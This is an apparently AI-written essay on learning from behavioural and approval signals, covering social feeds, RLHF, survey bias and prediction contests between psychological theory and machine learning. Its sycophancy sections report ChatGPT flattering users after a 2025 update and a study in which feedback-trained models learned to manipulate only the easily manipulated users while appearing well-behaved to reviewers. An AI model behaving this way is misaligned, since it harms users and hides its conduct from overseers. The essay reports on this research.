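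The test also changed several things at once. In Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, Brady said the team wasn't making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself", only evening out how much each user is heard. But a filter that makes toxic posts rarer depends on content. If most of the benefit came from that filter, platforms would have to decide what counts as toxic, which is harder to defend as neutral than limiting how often anyone's posts appear.

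### How approval made ChatGPT a flatterer

Feeds mostly learn from what people do, but chat assistants can also collect approval directly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which seems closer to measuring satisfaction than counting clicks. Learning from approval can still go wrong, as OpenAI found after it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

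In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

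A made-up example shows how an extra reward can make training favour flattery. Suppose the main reward model scores a candid answer 5 and a flattering one 4, while a model of users' ratings scores them 2 and 4. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the candid answer's combined score is 5 − 3w and the flattering answer's is always 4. The candid answer scores higher as long as w is below one third. Above that, training favours flattery, although neither reward model has changed. The switch is sudden, so a developer who raised the weight slowly might see no problem until it passed one third.

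OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't stop the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update on the strength of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision. Trying the model on more users might not have helped, because their approval was part of the problem. This account is OpenAI's diagnosis of its own mistake, and it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

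A simulation gives more direct evidence that training on approval can teach manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well towards everyone else. A developer reading a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Because the users were simulated, the study does not show how often such manipulation happens in real products.

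### Do people prefer the assistant that serves them worse?

Experiments with people suggest that flattery earns good ratings but has side effects that the ratings don't measure. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first compared 11 language models with people who gave advice. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than the human advisers did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

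In two experiments with 1,604 people, the researchers then randomly varied whether participants got flattering or less flattering advice about a conflict with another person. In one, participants chatted with an assistant about a real conflict of their own. Those who got flattering advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice as better, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that trained a model on these ratings, or on return visits, would therefore favour the advice that made people less willing to make amends.

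*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for politics, from three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and made people more certain of them, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable one and thought it was unbiased.

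Part of the study was an attempt to separate what people enjoyed from what changed their views. They enjoyed the validation, but the one-sided facts made their views more extreme. An assistant could perhaps respond warmly to people's feelings and give them both sides of the evidence without losing much approval.

Both studies measured attitudes and intentions soon after short conversations, so they can't show whether anyone lost a friend or stayed more extreme. Agreement isn't always a fault either, because some people in a conflict are right, and an assistant that pushed every user to apologise would harm them. The stronger evidence of a problem is that people gave higher ratings to agreement, and their ratings didn't reflect its effects on their attitudes and intentions. Paid annotators make a related mistake when they trust confident answers, but unlike users rating advice about their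 own behaviour, they have no stake in the quarrel.

### Surveys can mislead too

Satisfaction surveys share the difficulty with clicks, because an answer is also behaviour that someone has to interpret. Few people answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose 80 percent of a product's users are satisfied, but 2 percent of the satisfied users and 6 percent of the dissatisfied ones fill in the survey. Only 57 percent of the answers will be positive. Sending the survey to more people at the same response rates would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be close to 57 percent rather than 80.

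The choice of question also matters, because a platform that asks users "Did you enjoy this?" could keep a different algorithm from one that asks "Was this time well spent?" *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. But they felt that the second kind was a better use of their time, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

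People's standards also shift with what they have just been doing. Popowski and colleagues found that people who had been interviewed about their feeds gave lower ratings even to the feed built from their original description. Thinking about what they wanted had apparently made them harder to please. If a platform introduced such interviews and tracked average satisfaction, the score could fall even as the feeds improved.

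Some effects of a feed are hard for users to report because they can't see what it leaves out. Epstein and colleagues asked people which values they thought X's algorithm promoted, and people believed that it matched their own values considerably better than it did.

Asking people later can catch regret they didn't feel at the time, such as a viewer wishing the next morning that they had gone to bed. It is less useful for detecting flattery. If an assistant persuades a user that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault, the user may still be pleased with the advice a month later. To judge the advice, a researcher would also have to ask whether the two people are speaking again.

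## What keeps behavioural science and machine learning apart?

Psychologists and survey researchers routinely decide what to ask people and when, but few of them help to build training objectives. Kleinberg and colleagues note that psychologists often study how people use a finished algorithm but much less often advise on the behaviour it learns from. Researchers in the two fields want different things from data, and companies own most of it.

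### Explaining behaviour and predicting it

Kleinberg and colleagues describe two research cultures. Psychologists use data to test theories of the mind, while machine learning researchers use it to predict what people will do. A result that is important in one field can therefore hardly matter in the other. For example, Milkman and colleagues found that customers kept "should" films slightly longer before returning them. This is useful evidence about self-control, but it hardly helps a developer predict when a customer will return a DVD.

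The two fields can also define the same problem differently. Developers know that recommenders tend to narrow what people see, so some use "calibrated" recommendations, which match the variety in a person's past choices. If jazz made up 10 percent of what someone played last year, about 10 percent of their recommendations will be jazz. Kleinberg and colleagues object that people try too few new things, so their past choices understate how much variety they would like, and calibration repeats this mistake.

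Some work has also happened twice. Economists' dynamic discrete choice models and inverse reinforcement learning are largely separate inventions for inferring rewards from choices.

### Direction and magnitude

A developer who accepted the objection to calibration would still need to know how much jazz to recommend. If people explore too little, the share should be above 10 percent, but 12 percent would produce a very different service from 30. Kleinberg and colleagues say that psychologists mostly work with the direction of an effect, whereas a training objective also requires its size and functional form (the shape of the relationship).

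Research on impatience shows what a formal model adds. Someone may prefer $5 today to $10 tomorrow, yet prefer $10 next Sunday to $5 next Saturday. Psychologists had documented such reversals for decades before economists formalised them in the quasi-hyperbolic model, which multiplies the value of immediate rewards by b. If there is no other discounting, the first choice means 5b is more than 10, so b is above 2. If the same person would wait until tomorrow for $12, b is below 2.4. Economists can use such estimates to work out which taxes or savings schemes would leave people better off. But Kleinberg and colleagues think behavioural economists have formalised only a tiny share of the psychology that matters for training.

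There is some evidence that quantitative models help in practice. Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched a contest in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to test whether qualitative principles or quantitative models are better at influencing people's choices. Technion UK (2025) reports that a later study by Dan, Loewenstein and Ori Plonsky found that mathematical models can work better than psychological intuition.

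### From the laboratory to the platform

An effect measured carefully in a laboratory may differ in size elsewhere. *Beyond choice architecture* warns against assuming that a successful intervention will carry over from the laboratory to the real world, or even from one real setting to another.

Agan and colleagues' laboratory experiment on rushed choices supports the idea that haste contributes to bias in News Feed. But Facebook can't use it to estimate how much of the bias would disappear if users slowed down, because the subjects were choosing among strangers' film recommendations, while Facebook users scroll through their friends' posts.

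A platform also adapts to what people do, and a laboratory experiment may leave this out. For example, a laboratory test of the short-video platform's sleep reminders would have missed the rise in late-night use if participants had watched a fixed set of videos.

### What the records leave out

Companies and hospitals keep records to run their services, so the records often lack information that a psychologist would want, such as how long a radiologist had been working before a diagnosis. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that Facebook would need to know the race or religion of the friend behind each post to correct News Feed's bias. The audit needed this information for only a small sample, but correcting the bias would require it for everyone. Many users might object to a platform keeping such records, so some gaps in the data may be deliberate.

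In other cases the data are poor because nobody designed their collection well. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter argue in *Position* that survey methodology could improve training data and that few machine learning researchers are trained to collect data.

RLHF is an obvious place to apply this advice. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because developers collect, filter and combine people's judgements, and partly content moderation, because the results determine what a model may say. They focus on how developers select raters and instruct them on what to look for.

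D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current practice falls short of survey standards. Developers often don't establish whether their questions measure what they intend, or which population the raters represent. They tell raters in advance what counts as a good answer, and they filter out or merge disagreements.

Keeping only unanimous verdicts, in order to remove careless answers, can make a mild majority preference look like a strong one. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer B. At β = 1, a reward model fitted to everyone's votes gives A a reward ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, higher than B's. If the developer instead asks three raters about each such pair and keeps only the unanimous verdicts, A wins 0.6³/(0.6³ + 0.4³), or 77 percent, of the remaining pairs, and the reward gap triples to about 1.2.

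Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude from their experiments with the delivery game that feedback reflects the interface developers use to ask a question, as well as people's preferences. A survey researcher would therefore test several versions of a question before collecting many answers to one of them.

### Who has the data?

Outsiders can rarely run such tests on commercial systems. D'Alonzo and colleagues reviewed OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation, and concluded that companies disclose too little for anyone to assess whether their systems reflect a range of values. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Nvidia has released some large preference datasets, but many new projects use feedback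 from AI systems instead of human data.

Cost also helps keep the two fields apart. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues note in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that user studies are expensive and complicated, so researchers often simulate the feedback. Simulations let researchers check their methods against known answers, but can't reveal human errors that nobody thought to include.

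Researchers outside social media companies also have limited access to the feeds they study. Milli and colleagues needed a browser extension to see people's Twitter feeds, and could rerank only a handful of tweets for each person. Twitter could have run a much larger test on its own site and measured whether people came back.

### Do careers and journals play a part?

There is little direct evidence on what keeps the two fields apart. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* argues that some academic communities reward researchers for sharing their reviewers' assumptions. A field could then keep the same assumptions for decades even if different ones would predict behaviour better. The paper uses the example of risky choice, which behavioural researchers have studied for more than 70 years, in recent decades mostly with variants of prospect theory. It suggests open prediction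 contests as a remedy and cites one from 2015 in which BEAST, a model built on different assumptions, did well.

This result fits the argument, but it doesn't show that reviewers were to blame. Researchers may have kept using prospect theory because it explained a lot. The example also concerns conformity within one field, and gives little evidence about whether a psychologist damages their career by working on recommender systems.

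### Eye tracking and search results

Search engines are an early example of the two fields working together successfully. People are more likely to click on results near the top of the page, even when better ones appear further down. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that this "position bias" arises because people browsing results may stop at the first acceptable option, like Simon's house seller. Thorsten Joachims and colleagues measured the bias by tracking people's eyes, and the measurements led to better ranking algorithms.

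A simple correction treats the chance of a click as the chance that someone looks at a result, multiplied by the chance that they click once they have looked. The numbers in the table are made up.

| Position | Share who click | Share who look | Clicks among those who look |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 16% | 80% | 20% |
| Fifth | 8% | 20% | 40% |

A system that learned from the raw clicks would keep the first result at the top, although the fifth is twice as attractive to people who notice it. A click log doesn't contain the third column, but a small eye-tracking study can supply it. Developers can then use it to correct millions of clicks from people who weren't in the study.

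The correction assumes that position affects only where people look. If people also trust the first result because it comes first, 20 percent is still too high. The corrected figure also measures only which results people want to click on, so a result with a misleading headline could still do well. But it is better than the raw figure, and the correction was possible because someone had measured the size of the bias at each position.

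### Theory as an input to prediction

The most thorough comparisons of theory and machine learning are in a much narrower area, choices between gambles. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest in which teams trained models on people's choices in 210 problems and predicted the choices in 60 new ones. As a starting point, the organisers supplied BEAST, a model that assumes people respond mainly to an option's average payoff and to how often they would regret choosing it. For example, a 10 percent chance of $32 is worth $3.20 on average, but someone who takes it instead of a certain $3 will regret it nine times out of ten.

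The researchers scored each model by how many people they would have to observe before the average of those people's choices predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. A higher score is better.

| Submission | Rank out of 20 | Equivalent number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine learning with BEAST's predictions and components as inputs | 1 | 23.7 |
| Best model without machine learning, based on BEAST | 2 | 22.7 |
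| The only model without behavioural theory | 16 | 15.2 |

Theory clearly helped, but the benefit of adding machine learning was small and not statistically significant. The winner's predictions correlated at 0.96 with BEAST's. BEAST also had an advantage, because some of the organisers had helped develop it and the problems came from the same family as those in the 2015 contest.

The study also found that a list of known biases was not enough. When Plonsky and colleagues gave the winning program BEAST's components without BEAST's overall predictions, it did worse, because it needed a theory that already specified how the components combine. An older study of Hodgkin's disease had suggested that a list might be enough. In that study, pathologists named the biopsy features they thought mattered and predicted how long each patient would live. A formula that combined the features was far more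 accurate than the pathologists' predictions.

The choice of theory mattered too. On problems where people got no feedback, machine learning scored 16.8 with BEAST and 7.6 with the best version of prospect theory. However, *Beyond analytic bounds* describes a comparison of 58 published models in which a variant of prospect theory best predicted individuals' choices. Experts disagree about which behavioural theory of risky choice is best, so developers have no standard one to use.

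*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the contest study, tested the winning method, now called BEAST-GB, on two large datasets. BEAST-GB beat dozens of behavioural models and neural networks trained on extensive data, and it predicted choices well in experimental settings absent from its training data.

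### Would enough data make theory unnecessary?

Kleinberg and colleagues attribute to the machine learning culture the view that theory loses its value as data grow. A 210-problem contest can't refute this, because theory is most useful when data are scarce. Peterson and colleagues (2021) used a far larger dataset, choices13k, which *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) describes as more than 240,000 judgements on 13,000 problems. They trained a series of neural networks, starting with ones that had to follow existing theories and gradually removing the restrictions. The network with no restrictions predicted people's choices best.

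According to *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*, this exercise also gave psychologists a new theory, in which people combine several strategies depending on details such as a gamble's best and worst outcomes. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* reports a similar success with more than 90,000 decisions in two-player games. A neural network predicted the decisions better than the leading theories, and the researchers then modified it to produce a model they could interpret.

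Theory can even hinder prediction. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) used 1,000 pairs of gambles described in words, with phrases such as "the excitement of a larger possible gain" in place of numbers. After training on 900 of the pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted the share of people choosing each option with a typical error of 11 percentage points. Extra training on BEAST's predictions made no real difference. A model that used BEAST-style features extracted from the text had a typical error of 20 points. But a hybrid of theory and machine learning still beat GPT-4o on gambles described with numbers.

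These studies drew their test problems from the same collection as their training problems. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) examined how models perform when the collection changes. They tested models on choices13k, whose subjects took part online, and on data from the 2015 and 2018 contests, which they treat as laboratory data. The table shows each model's typical error in percentage points, converted from the paper's mean squared errors.

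| Model | 2015 contest | 2018 contest | Online |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network trained on online choices | 13.9 | 15.4 | 11.4 |
| The same, trained first on BEAST's predictions | 11.7 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| Network trained on BEAST's predictions, then 2015 choices | 7.3 | 8.0 | 16.6 |
| BEAST alone | 9.9 | 8.7 | 15.9 |

The network trained on the most human data predicted the contest choices worse than BEAST. Training it first on BEAST's predictions improved its results on all three tests, so theory helped even with data on 13,000 problems. But the models based on theory and contest data predicted the online choices poorly, so theory didn't guarantee accurate predictions in a new setting either.

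Thomas and colleagues suspected that some of the online subjects were guessing, because their choices were closer to an even split when one gamble was clearly better. For example, if 90 percent of attentive people choose the better gamble but 30 percent of subjects guess, only 78 percent of all subjects will choose it. Adding guesses and other random errors to the network trained on the 2015 data reduced its error on the online choices from 16.6 to 12.4 points. A developer could easily have mistaken these errors for part of how people evaluate risk.

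*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) shows more precisely when theory helps. The researchers used data from 44 groups of people who had said how much guaranteed money they would accept in place of various lotteries. When they trained and tested the models on the same group, two standard machine learning methods narrowly beat the economic models in 38 of the 44 cases. Prospect theory's errors were typically 6 percent larger than those of a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

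The result changed when they trained on one group and tested on another. They compared each model's error with the lowest error any of the models achieved when fitted directly to the new group. In the worst 5 percent of cases, prospect theory's error was at least 2.6 times that lowest error, and the random forest's was at least 6.4 times.

The random forest transferred worse than prospect theory mainly because the lotteries were new. Among thirty groups from different countries that had considered almost exactly the same lotteries, the two transferred about equally well. Andrews and colleagues explain this with a small example. Suppose a model's only training example is a person who values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3, and the model must then predict the value of a lottery with a 10 percent chance of $20 and a 90 percent chance of $10. A decision tree will predict $3, as it will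 for every lottery, even though this one pays at least $10. An economic model fitted to the same answer will predict nearly $11.

More varied data can reduce this advantage. The gap narrowed when Andrews and colleagues trained on three groups instead of one. They didn't test large language models, which start with much broader knowledge. One such model, Centaur, kept its lead over specialised psychological models when researchers altered the tasks. Theory is most useful for predicting how people will respond to something unlike anything in the records, such as a feed without autoplay.

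### Starting with imperfect corrections

In 2023, Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no formal technique that combined psychology and machine learning to solve inversion problems, but they proposed three ways to begin.

They first propose comparing several kinds of behaviour. Clicking on an article takes little thought, while reading to the end or commenting may take more. If content gets many clicks but few people finish it, the clicks are probably a poor guide to what people want. Developers must still check what each behaviour means, since replies on X barely reflected users' values even though writing a reply takes more effort than pressing "like".

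Giving the slower behaviours more weight reduces bias but may not remove it. Suppose psychologists rate how automatic a behaviour is, with zero meaning fully deliberate. Quick clicks score 3 and show a 12-point bias towards people's own group, while comments score 2 and show an 8-point bias. If the bias falls in a straight line, fully deliberate choices have none. If it shrinks by a third at each step, they have a bias of about 3.6 points. Both curves fit the data perfectly, so the developer needs a psychological theory to choose between them.

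The second proposal is to use small surveys to interpret large logs, much as eye tracking helped researchers correct search click data. A platform could ask a few thousand people how satisfied they were, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and apply the result to similar people and content. The makers of the smart pantry might learn that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of crisps a week, while 18-year-old athletes mind much less.

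Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this works only while the relationship between behaviour and satisfaction stays the same. Using that relationship to rank content could change it. If people who finish articles tend to be satisfied and a platform starts rewarding finished articles, publishers may write shorter ones, and finishing one would then be weaker evidence of satisfaction. The platform would have to repeat the survey regularly.

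Finally, they argue that a developer can act on a partial answer. Suppose a platform estimates from surveys and logs that a viewer really wanted between 30 and 50 percent of the gossip videos they watched, and between 60 and 90 percent of the science videos. The ranges don't overlap, so the platform can favour science without knowing either figure exactly. If they did overlap, it could ask the viewer about those two kinds of video before changing the feed.
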